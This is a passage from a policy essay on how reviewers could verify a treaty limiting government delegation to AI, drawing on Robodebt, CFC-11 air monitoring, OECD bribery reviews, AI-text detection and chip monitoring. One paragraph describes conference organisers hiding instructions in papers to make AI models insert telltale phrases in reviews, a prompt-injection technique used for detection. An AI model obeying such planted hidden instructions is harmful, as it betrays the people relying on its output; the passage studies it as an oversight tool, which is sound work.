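
Australia's "robodebt" scheme is a useful test of the alternatives, although it used simple arithmetic and no AI. From 2015 the government compared people's welfare payments with an average of their yearly income, and demanded repayment when the two didn't match. Staff had previously checked these cases by hand. The method gave wrong answers for anyone whose income varied during the year, and it was unlawful. The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in late 2019.

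Many people saw the problem early. Recipients knew they were being charged debts they didn't recognise, and volunteers set up a website to collect their stories. In 2017, the civil servants' union criticised the loss of human checks, and Colleen Taylor, who worked on the scheme, warned the head of her department that the scheme was treating people unfairly. The national ombudsman also investigated that year, but a royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office about the legal advice they had received. The scheme's method stayed in use until a legal aid service took a test case to court.

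Civil servants' unions would be the most useful of these witnesses for many government offices, because their members know how long they have for each file and what happens to people who disagree with the system too often. But delegation removes the staff who could serve as witnesses. The invented agency had 60 caseworkers who could have described the change and now has two, who may be worried about their own jobs, so reviewers would do well to interview former staff.

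Groups that represent claimants or consumers, or that campaign for digital rights, can see patterns that no single claimant could. For example, 500 refusal letters with the same wording suggest that nobody wrote them individually. The campaign group Panoptykon reported how rarely Polish clerks changed the job centre algorithm's answer. Such groups already send "shadow" reports to the UN's torture committee, and an agreement on delegation could let them submit similar reports. They usually have little money, though, and depend on laws that give the public access to government records.

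Ombudsmen can often demand files that campaigners would never get, and in some countries they can investigate without waiting for a complaint. They are well placed to compare refusals with the evidence in the file. But as Robodebt shows, an ombudsman who has to rely on a department's own account can be misled in the same way as a committee in Geneva.

Professional bodies might be better than any of these at judging whether control is effective. A medical association can tell whether a doctor had enough time and information to reject an AI system's diagnosis, and it can back a member who refuses to sign. But professions defend their monopolies, and a medical association might call a safe and useful system dangerous because it lets nurses do doctors' work. Many of the people whose decisions AI may take over, such as benefits caseworkers and ministers' advisers, have no comparable body.

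AI developers know some things that nobody else does. A company that supplies a ministry may be able to see that the ministry's use of its model has risen tenfold in a year, which would be worth asking about. But it usually can't see whether officials follow the model's answers, and its contract may forbid it to share what it does see. It also earns more when its customers delegate more. Reviewers could reasonably get figures from developers, but it would be odd to let developers speak for the people affected.

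No single group represents the people affected in every case, so copying the ILO's two fixed seats would leave many of them unrepresented. It would be better to separate the right to send evidence from the right to help run the process. Any person or organisation could send relevant evidence, and reviewers could open a case based on it. A smaller number of groups, including claimants' groups, unions and employers, could question governments at the public hearing. No group should be able to block the list of cases, because the dispute over the right to strike once stopped the ILO's hearings.

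Reviewers would also need to be careful about what they infer from the amount of evidence, because countries with free unions, newspapers and campaign groups will produce more complaints than countries without. Ma worried about this with labour complaints and reran the analysis without the countries that had the best labour rights. If an agreement on delegation covered both the United States and China, a simple count of complaints would almost certainly make the United States look worse.

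### Whistleblowers

The only likely witness to a breach in the cabinet office, or in an AI laboratory that lets its models choose the research projects, is somebody who works there. An agreement could require each state to protect employees who report a breach, and to let them write to the international reviewers without going through a manager or a ministry.

The ILO's procedures offer little help with this because they are designed for organisations. A union can file a complaint in its own name without naming its members, which gives them some protection. A whistleblower in an office of eight people is much easier to identify. If reviewers asked a government about the hospital decision a week after receiving a tip, the prime minister's staff could probably guess who had sent it. Reviewers could reduce the risk by asking several offices the same question at once, or by waiting until the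 next scheduled report to ask it.

Reviewers would also have to treat a tip as a reason to ask questions, not as proof. An official who lost an argument over the hospital might sincerely blame the AI system and still be wrong. But a tip with a name and a date lets reviewers ask for a particular document, such as the advice the minister received before the decision.

Legal protection alone may not bring many people forward. Colleen Taylor spoke up inside her department because she could see that the scheme was harming people. An adviser who asks an AI system to rank three hospitals may see no harm, because the ranking is quick and well argued and the minister is pleased with it. Yet that adviser is the person best placed to report the delegation. The treaty, or the training that comes with it, would have to make clear to such people that reviewers want to hear about cases like this. Many would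 still say nothing, and in a state that punishes leaks severely, almost nobody would write to an international body, even if the government had signed the treaty.

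## Measuring what governments do not report

If the government leaves the hospital decision out of its report and nobody in the cabinet office writes to the reviewers, they will learn about it only if they can detect delegation from outside. Researchers have detected two other hidden practices this way, making a banned gas and bribing foreign officials.

### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, relies on governments to tell the UN's Ozone Secretariat how much of each restricted chemical they produce. One of these chemicals is CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in insulating foam. The treaty required every country to stop making it by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

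CFC-11 also escapes into the air, where anyone with a good enough instrument can measure it. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys a little under 2% of it each year. If the concentration falls more slowly than that, new emissions must be making up the difference. Scientists expected some emissions, because old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, but they expected the leaks to shrink.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the fall in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that global emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, an increase of about 25% (13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year).

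Shifting air currents high in the atmosphere could have slowed the decline in the gas's concentration, and Montzka and colleagues accepted that they might account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions. But emissions come mostly from the Northern Hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between north and south had grown by 50%. In computer simulations with constant emissions, it did not grow at all. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to leak twice as fast as 15 years earlier. If demolished buildings had been releasing the gas, emissions should have risen first in the rich countries that used most of it in the 1970s, yet American emissions fell. The remaining explanation was new production that nobody had reported.

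Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii gave the first clue to where the extra CFC-11 was coming from. After 2012, autumn air samples with more CFC-11 also tended to contain more of other industrial chemicals, and wind records traced the air back to eastern Asia. Stations on islands in South Korea and Japan were close enough to narrow the search. By 2019 scientists had attributed at least 40% to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, but they could not locate the source of the rest.

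### From air samples to factories

Air samples can trace emissions to a region but not to a company. *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* (Hays, 2018) reported that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, gathered evidence from CFC-11 traders and 18 Chinese factories. The group concluded that illegal production for the foam industry was the likely cause of the CFC-11 emissions, according to its *Montreal Protocol takes steps to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs*.

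The treaty's members moved quickly by diplomatic standards, agreeing within two months of the paper that an "urgent response" was needed. In November 2018 they expressed "serious concern" in UNEP's *Decision XXX/3* and asked their scientific panel for a fuller report. China stepped up its factory inspections and reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production plants, according to the German science news service idw. But the inspectors said they had found very little of the banned chemicals compared with what the air samples implied.

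Other governments could check the inspectors' claims against the next air samples instead of taking them on trust. In 2019, before the pandemic closed any factories, global emissions were about 52,000 tonnes, 18,000 below the previous year and similar to the level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China had fallen to 5,000 tonnes, about 10,000 below their 2014–2017 average. That drop accounted for roughly 60% of the global decline, plus or minus 30 percentage points, so producers elsewhere had probably stopped too.

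CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls the episode the "first known substantive violation" of the treaty. Stephen Montzka, who led the original study, said in NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* that "it's pretty hard to solve a problem you don't know exists". The foam that manufacturers made with the illegal gas may hold 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of it and will leak for decades, so some of the damage is still to come.

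Treaty members have since begun to expand air measurements in important regions, according to the University of Bristol (2021). They have more discrepancies to investigate, including one that the American environmental group NRDC describes for HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. Reported emissions dropped substantially around 2014, but air measurements showed no such drop. Eastern and northern China could account for 20% to 50% of the gap.

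The measurements that exposed CFC-11 production came partly from NOAA, an American government agency, but NOAA didn't need China's permission to take them because air crosses borders. It also helped that legal production was supposed to be zero, so any unexplained emissions were suspicious. An agreement on delegation would probably allow a lot of it. If a state may let AI settle up to 30% of its visa applications, an outside measurement has to distinguish 30% from 45% to reveal a breach.

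### Reviewing how countries punish foreign bribery

Air monitoring cannot detect bribery. The OECD's anti-bribery convention, in force since 1999, requires its members to make bribing a foreign official a crime under their own laws. A country puts its companies at a disadvantage if it prosecutes them while other countries do not prosecute theirs, so the members review one another.

The reviews became more demanding in stages. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, explain that reviewers checked the wording of national laws in the first round and mostly checked how governments applied them in the second. In the third round, from 2010 to 2015, they examined whether governments were punishing bribery. They visited each country and wrote up how it had handled particular companies. In Australia's report, they complained that police had received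 28 foreign bribery referrals but only one case had led to prosecutions. No country can block a report on its own, because the reviewing group needs the agreement of every member but one.

Jongen (2021), in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*, surveyed 74 and interviewed 17 of the officials and OECD staff who take part in the reviews. They thought the reviews were good at revealing what governments did and putting pressure on them, but that the pressure led to compliance only where there was political will. Participants may be inclined to think well of their own work. Jongen points out that there are no reliable figures on how much foreign bribery takes place, so nobody can easily check whether the reviews reduce it.

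Counting cases doesn't solve this. New investigations by member countries rose from 80 in the four years before the third round to 150 in the four years after it. As with child labour inspections in Guatemala, the change could reflect how hard officials were looking.

Asking companies directly is worse. In an annual survey of foreign firms in Vietnam, the share of firms from member countries that declined to answer a standard question about bribes rose from about 26% before the third round to 33% afterwards. Firms with more to fear from prosecutors at home had apparently stopped answering. The survey could therefore have shown a fall in admitted bribery even if firms were paying as many bribes as before.

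### Counting bribes without a confession

Jensen and Malesky avoided this problem with a "list experiment", which estimates how common a practice is without revealing who does it. They gave a randomly chosen half of the firms a list of three harmless ways to speed up registering a business in Vietnam: following the procedures on a website, hiring a local law or consulting firm, and looking for a domestic partner that had already registered. The other half got the same list with a fourth item, paying an informal charge. Each manager reported only how many of the items the firm had done, not which ones.

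Suppose 100 managers get the short list and report a total of 160 activities, while another 100 get the long list and report 185. The managers were assigned to the lists at random, so the two groups should have used websites, lawyers and partners about equally often. The 25 extra activities must then be informal charges, so about 25 managers in the second group paid one. A manager who answered "two" has not admitted to paying a charge, because both activities could have been harmless.

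The method does not protect a manager who has done everything on the long list, because answering "four" reveals the bribe. Few firms in Vietnam gave answers that high. The actual averages were 1.629 for the short list and 1.882 for the long one, so about 25.3% of firms had paid a bribe to register. This is probably an underestimate, because some firms pay a law firm that passes on the bribe, and hiring a law firm is one of the harmless items on the list.

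To see whether the third round of reviews had any effect, Jensen and Malesky compared firms that registered before 2010 with firms that registered later. Among firms from member countries, the share paying bribes fell by eight percentage points, from 30%. In their preferred analysis, which adjusts for factors such as industry and size, it fell by 19.3 points relative to firms from other countries. But 14.4 of those points came from a rise in bribery by firms from countries outside the convention, and the share among member countries' firms fell by only about five points.

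Firms whose home governments had investigated or punished at least one overseas bribe in the previous year cut bribery by 22.5 points relative to firms outside the convention. Jensen and Malesky's estimates imply that bribery by these firms fell by about eight points from the earlier period, although they describe the 22.5 points as that fall. Firms whose governments had done neither bribed about as often as before.

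The study cannot show that the visits caused the change. It treats 2010 as the turning point for every member, including countries reviewed years later, on the reasonable assumption that firms reacted to the published schedule. Britain also passed a tough new bribery law that year, partly because of its commitments under the convention, and the share of British firms paying bribes fell from 45% to 24%. Still, the list experiment provided an estimate of bribery that didn't depend on prosecutors or confessions, which the OECD's reviewers had lacked. Good Authority, a politics site, published a plain account of the method by the two researchers.

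### What AI companies can see

Delegation has no equivalent of an air sample, but AI companies hold evidence that is a little like one. When a government office uses a model over the internet, its requests pass through the computers of the developer or a cloud provider.

Anthropic has published figures on how people use its Claude models since early 2025. Software sorts conversations by task and by how much of the work the user hands over, so staff don't need to read them. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that users had given Claude a whole task with little further discussion in 39% of chatbot conversations, up from 27% about eight months earlier. Among businesses that had connected Claude to their own software, 77% of use followed an automated pattern, compared with about half in the chatbot.

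Reviewers of delegation would want to know about a jump of 12 points in eight months. But the figures describe tasks handed over to Claude, such as translating a leaflet, and most of these are not decisions about anyone. They also can't show whether an official considered Claude's answer before acting on it.

The published data also have large gaps. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, but they studied only consumer accounts, and a ministry would normally have an organisational account. If a ministry downloaded a model and ran it on its own machines, no developer would have a record of its requests.

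### Asking the staff

Officials know whether they read the files, but it is hard to get them to admit it when they don't. In a 2025 study with the accounting firm KPMG, Nicole Gillespie of the University of Melbourne and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the workers they asked, 57% said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. That is a surprisingly large share to admit it, and others may have done the same without saying so.

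Most of this hidden use is probably harmless, such as polishing an email, so a survey for reviewers would need to ask about decisions. A list experiment would suit the subject well. Half the caseworkers in a country could get a list of ordinary events, such as working through lunch, asking a colleague for advice and losing a file. The other half would get the same list with one more item, "signed a decision that AI had proposed without opening the file".

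List experiments keep answers anonymous, but they need very large samples. Jensen and Malesky's estimate used more than 5,000 firms and still had a margin of error of about five points either way. If people answered honestly, a direct question would achieve the same precision with fewer than 300. With answers as varied as those in Vietnam, a list experiment in a ministry with 400 caseworkers would have a margin of about 20 points, which would make the estimate nearly useless. Reviewers could therefore use the method to estimate delegation across a country's whole benefits service, but not to detect it in a single office.

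Researchers also have to reach the staff without going through their managers. The country's chamber of commerce supported the Vietnamese survey. A government that wanted to hide delegation could refuse to let researchers contact its officials, though unions might be able to send the questions to their members instead.

### Detecting AI-written text

Researchers can look for signs of AI writing in published documents without anyone's cooperation. Dmitry Kobak of the University of Tübingen and colleagues (2025) counted words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and found that some, such as "delves", had become far more common than expected from earlier trends. They concluded that AI had helped to write at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Like the work on CFC-11, this method compares what researchers observe with what they would have expected. It doesn't identify which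 authors used AI.

Authors disclose far less AI use than researchers detect. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu (2025) searched about 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 and found that authors disclosed any use of AI in only 76 of them, or 0.1%. The detected and disclosed shares come from different samples, and some journals don't ask authors to disclose help with language. Even so, the detected share is more than a hundred times the disclosed share, so a treaty that relied on officials to declare their use of AI would probably miss most of it.

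Weixin Liang of Stanford University and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024. Researchers could apply the same method to a ministry's refusal letters if claimants' groups collected enough of them.

However, the person or system that wrote a letter may not have made the decision in it. If a caseworker thought hard about a claim and then asked a model to write a kinder refusal, a text detector would flag the letter. The detector would miss an agency that let a model decide every claim but sent out standard letters written by a lawyer.

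Detecting AI-written text is more useful when the text contains the judgement. Scientists who review papers for a conference are supposed to assess them personally, and their reviews largely determine which papers get in. Pangram, a company that sells detection software, classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, as fully AI-written. Written reasons for court judgments or asylum refusals might allow a similar check, although detectors make mistakes and officials can edit a draft until it no longer sounds like AI.

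### Tenders and test cases

Reviewers can use procurement records, as they can government AI registers, to identify which offices to ask about, but spending is a poor measure of use. In August 2025 OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, so an agency could have given it to thousands of officials without any visible change in its budget.

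Reviewers could learn more by sending test cases through a service, a method researchers use to study discrimination. Corrado Giulietti and colleagues (2019) emailed simple questions to about 19,000 local public offices in the United States and found that senders with distinctively black names got a reply about four percentage points less often. To test for delegation, reviewers might submit visa applications containing an error that any attentive person would catch, such as a birth certificate dated before the applicant's mother was born. They could also record when each answer arrived and how long it took, since a detailed refusal sent within 40 seconds at three in the morning probably didn't involve much human thought.

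In 2026 the organisers of ICML, another AI conference, hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, telling any AI model that read the file to include certain phrases in its review. This caught about 800 reviews by some 500 people who had agreed not to use AI. The method worked only on reviewers who gave the file to a model and didn't notice the odd phrases in its answer, but those are roughly the people who aren't exercising effective control.

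An agency could defeat some of these tests by delaying its answers or filtering out hidden text. Submitting a false claim for benefits is a crime in most countries, so the treaty would have to authorise the tests, and the agency would need a way to cancel any payment. Reviewers should also submit few test cases, because each one takes time from real applicants. Test cases work only for services that deal with the public, so reviewers could not use them to check how a cabinet office decides whether to close a hospital.

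### Monitoring chips and data centres

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns hardware. Advanced AI needs specialised chips that a few companies make and that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors have something physical to count.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six separate ways to check what large collections of chips are doing:

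- Security features inside the chips could record the work they do.
- Devices on the cables could intercept data passing between chips.
- Sensors could measure power use and compare it with the work a state has declared.
- Whistleblowers could report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies could look for hidden data centres.

A state would declare how it used its chips, and the checks would test whether the declaration was true and covered all of its chips. Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, so a state trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. They also say the technical methods will probably be easy to evade until engineers make substantial progress.

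*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Existing rules depend on companies' own figures for computing power, much as the Montreal Protocol depended on governments' production figures. Electricity use is easier to observe, but it isn't enough on its own to distinguish training an AI model from simulating the climate.

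Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about verifying agreements without new technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. But Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a model while it is in use, which is when delegation happens. One approach they find promising is to secure a model so tightly that it can't leave a data centre, and then monitor that data centre closely.

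Most delegation also uses far less computing than these methods are designed to detect. Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computing. The invented benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year. If each file contains 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, a server with eight chips that reads 5,000 tokens a second could read them all in less than five days. Running 2,000 chips for two months involves about 3,000 times as much computing. Inspectors who could account for 99.9% of the computing in a data centre of that size might still miss the processing of a year of the country's disability claims.

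Even perfect records from the agency's server would show only what the model had recommended, not whether the caseworker had read the file.

AI laboratories are a more promising case for hardware monitoring. They use enormous numbers of chips, and their research decisions often lead to experiments that run on those chips. If records showed that a model had proposed an experiment and that the same code started running two seconds later, no person could have considered the proposal. A longer delay would prove little, since a researcher may or may not have spent the time reviewing it. Monitoring could therefore reveal the most extreme delegation in the laboratories, where outsiders otherwise see almost nothing. But it would also require laboratories to expose the work they most want to keep secret.

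Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for systems like those of 2024, but that it might be extremely hard for more capable ones. Limits on delegation pose an additional problem, because a model asked whether to close a hospital can't determine whether the minister will weigh its advice or simply follow it.

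### Who would hold the measurements

Unlike sampling the air over Hawaii, measuring delegation nearly always involves confidential information. Requests to a model may contain medical histories. Even totals can reveal too much, since a figure for "immigration appeals, Malta" might describe the work of a handful of officials. Companies can reduce this risk by publishing only broad categories, but that makes the data less useful to reviewers.

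Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. They suggest analysing the records on secure computers that both sides trust and releasing only the result. A simpler version might be enough for usage data. A developer could count how often customers in a country use its models to assess benefit claims, and an independent auditor could check the count without taking the underlying requests away.

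Developers would also object, because rivals could learn from a company's usage figures which markets are growing. A company that publishes the data voluntarily can stop, or change its categories, just when the trend becomes embarrassing. A treaty could require states to make large developers report under fixed definitions, but still only the developers could see all the raw data.

Governments may be even less comfortable with such reporting. If an American company reported how often French ministries used its models to decide asylum claims, France might reasonably regard this as foreign spying on its civil service. China's ministries presumably use Chinese models, so reviewers would depend on companies that answer to the government under review. Air samples from Korea and Japan were convincing partly because China had no control over the instruments. The nearest equivalents for delegation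 are methods that need nobody's permission, such as collecting refusal letters from claimants and timing the answers to real applications. These methods are crude, but they would cast doubt on a ministry's report of careful human review if its letters kept arriving within a minute of the application.

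## Whether periodic review can notice gradual change in time

Reviewers might learn from a stream of refusal letters, each issued within a minute, that something is wrong at a ministry, but they need its reports to see how much has changed since their last review. Those reports arrive years apart, so the ministry could hand over most of its decisions to AI between reports. It could also hand over so few each time that no single report causes alarm. More frequent reports would help with the fast change, but they could make the slow change harder to see because each report would differ even less from the last.

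### How old the latest figures can get

Every published figure has a date on which the government stopped counting. The government then writes its report and the reviewers examine it, so the figure is already some months old when the public first sees it. It keeps ageing until the next reviewed report replaces it. Just before that happens:

greatest age = reporting interval + time to write + time to review

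Governments have usually had to send their reports to the ILO by 1 September. The ILO's experts meet in late November and early December and publish their review in February. If a government stops collecting figures at the end of May, it has three months to write its report, and the ILO takes about six more to review it and publish. Governments report every three, four or six years, depending on the convention.

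| Reporting interval | Age when published | Average age of the latest figures | Greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9 months | 2 years 3 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 4 years | 9 months | 2 years 9 months | 4 years 9 months |
| 6 years | 9 months | 3 years 9 months | 6 years 9 months |

The Conference Committee doesn't question governments until June, about four months after publication.

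These numbers hold only if governments and reviewers are on time. If a government skips one three-year report, its last figures can become six years and nine months old. The ILO's experts limit this kind of delay by repeating an unanswered comment for at most three years, then assessing the country from public information even without a report. This works better for labour law, which is public, than for override rates, which usually aren't. Elsewhere the reviewers cause much of the delay. Spain waited five years for the UN's committee on racial discrimination to review its report, and the plan for an eight-year review cycle at the UN's committee on children's rights appears to have stalled, according to Leiden Law Blog's *The Committee on the Rights of the Child 101* (2026).

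Faster reviewing makes little difference when the interval between reports is long. METR published its 11-week assessment of Anthropic's research in early November 2026, soon after finishing. If the ILO's experts worked at that pace, the greatest age of the information under a three-year interval would fall from three years and nine months to about three and a half years. Annual reports would cut it to one year and nine months, even at the experts' present pace.

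### The ILO's new timetable

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is switching to one online form per subject, which will make reports simpler but not more frequent. Its Governing Body approved the change in November 2025, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026), and expected the computing to cost $700,000.

In most subjects that include a fundamental convention, such as child labour, governments will still report on the fundamental conventions every three years and on the more technical ones every six. They will also still report every six years on subjects with only technical conventions, such as wages. Labour inspection and labour administration will move to a new four-year cycle.

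The ILO suspended regular reports for 2026, except for a government's first report on a convention, early reports that the experts had requested, and reports that the Conference Committee or the Governing Body wanted on particular cases. From 2027 to 2034, it will phase in the new reports by subject and by the first letter of a country's name.

To show governments what to expect, the ILO drew up a schedule for an imaginary country called Utopia. Utopia owes 25 reports over the eight years, two in some years and five in 2031. It first reports on working time in 2034. There were no regular reports in 2026, and the new forms replace the old ones from 2027, so Utopia's previous regular report on working time would date from 2025 at the latest, at least nine years earlier. Writing and review take another nine months, so its published figures on working time could be almost ten years old when new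 ones replace them.

A gap like that is tolerable for rules on working hours, which most countries rarely change, but it would not be tolerable under an agreement on delegation while its forms were being changed. The ILO also decided that other governments may read a report only after the experts have examined it, and that a government may restrict parts of its report. Under the same rules, a rival government that might have spotted an omission in September would have to wait until the following year to see the report.

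### From under 1% to 26% in six months

Some delegation has already moved much faster than these timetables. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, instead gives the starting point as 1% in March.

Suppose Anthropic had been a ministry that closed its figures at the end of February 2026 and reported every three years on the ILO's calendar. Reviewers would have published "under 1%" at the end of November 2026, three months after the true figure reached 26%, and the next figure in November 2029.

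This estimate covers only one company, Anthropic, which used its own models to rate its own work. It also doesn't quite measure delegation. Anthropic said that Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research and wasn't fully autonomous in any part of it. Someone may lead a project while a supervisor rejects half of their ideas, and the estimate doesn't show how often Anthropic's researchers rejected Claude's ideas.

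It is also not a forecast for governments, because Anthropic makes the model, employs people unusually keen to use it, and can change how they work without a parliament's approval. A benefits agency has to run a tender, connect the system to old databases and perhaps get a law amended. Those preparations might take five years, but the agency may then switch over all its claims in a month, and its figures would jump.

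Fujimoto and Benz observe that AI may have changed by the time lengthy arms control talks finish. A questionnaire can become outdated in the same way. If states agreed on its wording in 2027 and reported every six years, they would still be answering questions about 2027 software in 2033.

### Changes too small to alarm anyone

Suppose an agreement requires reviewers to investigate whenever the share of visa applications that AI decides has risen by at least five percentage points since the last report. In one country, the share starts at 10% and rises by four points each reporting cycle.

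| Report | Share AI settles | Rise since last report | Rise since baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | – | – |
| First | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Tenth | 50% | 4 points | 40 points |

The alarm never goes off, even when AI decides half of all applications. If reviewers instead measure the rise from the baseline, a fixed starting measurement, it goes off at the second report. They need no new data to do this because they already have the first figure. But under a three-year cycle, the experts would publish that second report six years and nine months after the baseline date.

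People make the same mistake without any formal rule. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so underestimated how far stocks had fallen. An official who joined the visa service when AI decided 40% of applications would probably not find 44% unusual.

Choosing the baseline is harder than using it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 measured most countries' greenhouse gas emissions against their 1990 level. Russia's target was to stay at that level, but its emissions were already more than a third lower because its industry had collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up, so the target required no cuts. A government that expected limits on delegation could secure a similarly loose limit by automating quickly before the baseline year, or by using a broader definition of delegation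 in that year than afterwards. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to do this by choosing a year that had already passed, though few agencies would have kept the necessary records.

Reorganising an agency can also change its reported share of decisions delegated to AI. If a visa office merges with a passport office that uses no AI, the combined share is lower than the visa office's was, even though neither office has changed how it makes decisions. Statisticians handle such breaks by calculating the figure under both the old and new structures for a year, and reviewers could require the same.

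Sampling error can also hide small changes. In the invented benefits agency, caseworkers who couldn't see the AI's proposal reached a different outcome in 8% of 1,000 files. If the true figure rises by one percentage point a year, reviewers can't reliably detect the rise from one year to the next, because the difference between two samples of that size has a margin of error of about two and a half points. After four years the rise would usually be large enough to detect, but only if reviewers compared the new sample with the first one.

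Reviewers can also look at the trend. Each report could repeat all earlier figures and show when the share would reach the agreed limit at its current rate of increase. The visa service's share, rising four points every three years, would reach a limit of 30% fifteen years after the baseline. The ILO's experts already compare figures over time, as they did with Guatemala's labour inspections. A straight-line projection is unreliable, though, when an agency tests a system on 2% of cases for several years and then applies it to all of them.

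### The rule against backward steps

Human rights lawyers have faced a similar problem with gradual cuts to welfare and public services. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, commits countries to progress as their resources allow, so poor countries aren't expected to provide good schools and hospitals at once. This makes a breach hard to define. In 1990 the committee that oversees the treaty added a presumption against going backwards. Governments must consider any "deliberately retrogressive measures" with the greatest care and fully justify them. Reviewers can therefore compare a health service with the country's own past and ask the government to explain a decline, without having to decide how good the service ought to be.

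An agreement on delegation could likewise require a state to justify any fall in the share of decisions under effective human control, whatever level it started from.

The most encouraging precedent comes from a different treaty, the European Social Charter. Greek pensioners complained about a series of pension cuts their government made during the debt crisis. In December 2012 the Charter's supervisory committee accepted that some of the cuts might have been lawful on their own but found that their cumulative effect violated the Charter. Reviewers of delegation need this kind of reasoning because each handover may be defensible by itself. However, the Greek case began with a complaint rather than a periodic review, and the pensioners could add up their losses in euros.

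The rule has been weaker in routine review. As governments cut spending after the 2008 financial crisis, the chair of the UN committee wrote to them in 2012 that cuts had to be temporary, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and had to protect a minimum level of each right. The legal scholar Ben Warwick argued in 2016 that the committee had changed its approach to backward steps. A finance ministry can describe almost any cut as necessary, and "temporary" has no fixed length.

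The word "deliberately" would cause the most trouble in applying the rule to delegation. A minister who cuts pensions signs a law, but caseworkers can gradually stop opening files, or a supplier's update can start ranking applications, without anyone having to sign anything. The rule would have to cover any decline, intended or not.

The rule would also treat countries unequally. A country that let AI decide 5% of its visa applications would have to justify reaching 10%, while a neighbour already at 60% could stay there without explanation. This would reward governments for automating early, just as a badly chosen baseline does. Governments would also have to defend some declines in human decision-making that were improvements, such as when an AI system made fewer mistakes than tired officials. It would be somewhat fairer to set the same ceiling for every country and apply the rule only below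 it.

### Reports outside the timetable

The ILO can shorten the interval for one country. Its experts may ask for an early report, and the Governing Body can request an update as often as it meets. The ILO did this with Myanmar, where the military seized power in 2021. In November 2025 the Governing Body gave the authorities until 15 January 2026 to report before its spring meeting, then set another deadline of 21 September. In the spring it recorded the release of some detained trade unionists but no credible progress towards carrying out the ILO's recommendations. The Governing Body also discussed Russia's war in Ukraine at three consecutive meetings between June 2025 and April 2026, largely repeating its earlier position.

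The review process can follow events every few months, but the events it followed were a coup and an invasion, which were obvious without a report. For early reports to catch gradual change, an agreement would need triggers that don't depend on a shocking event. For example, a state might have to report within 90 days when an agency first lets AI propose outcomes in a tenth of its decisions, or when it has cut a quarter of the staff who used to make them. The agency would know that it had passed either threshold but might not disclose it, given how few governments report their subsidies on time.

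Continuous data would depend less on an official deciding to report. Since the mid-1990s, large American power stations have measured their sulphur dioxide emissions hourly and sent the readings to the federal environment agency every quarter. Nearly all have complied, partly because those that exceed their allowances are fined automatically. A benefits agency's software could likewise count the AI's proposals and the caseworkers' changes to them, and the agency could publish the totals every quarter. If publication took a month, the latest figures would never be more than about four months old. Experts could still examine the figures in depth every three years, and the blind samples could be annual.

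Anthropic has begun something like this voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

One of the first results shows that such data may measure checking by software rather than by people. According to KSL, Anthropic screened every action its agents took and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or over 21,000 in total. No staff could read a billion decisions in a month, so software must have done nearly all of the screening. A government could publish an equally impressive figure even if its officials had read none of the decisions.

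### When the staff and skills have gone

Out-of-date figures are less of a problem if a country can easily reverse the changes they show. If the invented benefits agency cut about 20 caseworkers a year, it would go from 60 to two in three years, within a single reporting cycle.

The fewer experienced staff remain when a reviewer notices the decline, the longer rebuilding takes. If one experienced caseworker can train three newcomers a year, and each newcomer can do the same the year after, an agency that still has 20 caseworkers can have 80 after one year. An agency with two can have eight after one year and 32 after two, and gets back to 60 only during the third. An agency with none has to find retired caseworkers or write the training course from scratch.

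The remaining staff may also have lost some of their skill. Evidence for this kind of loss comes from four Polish medical centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

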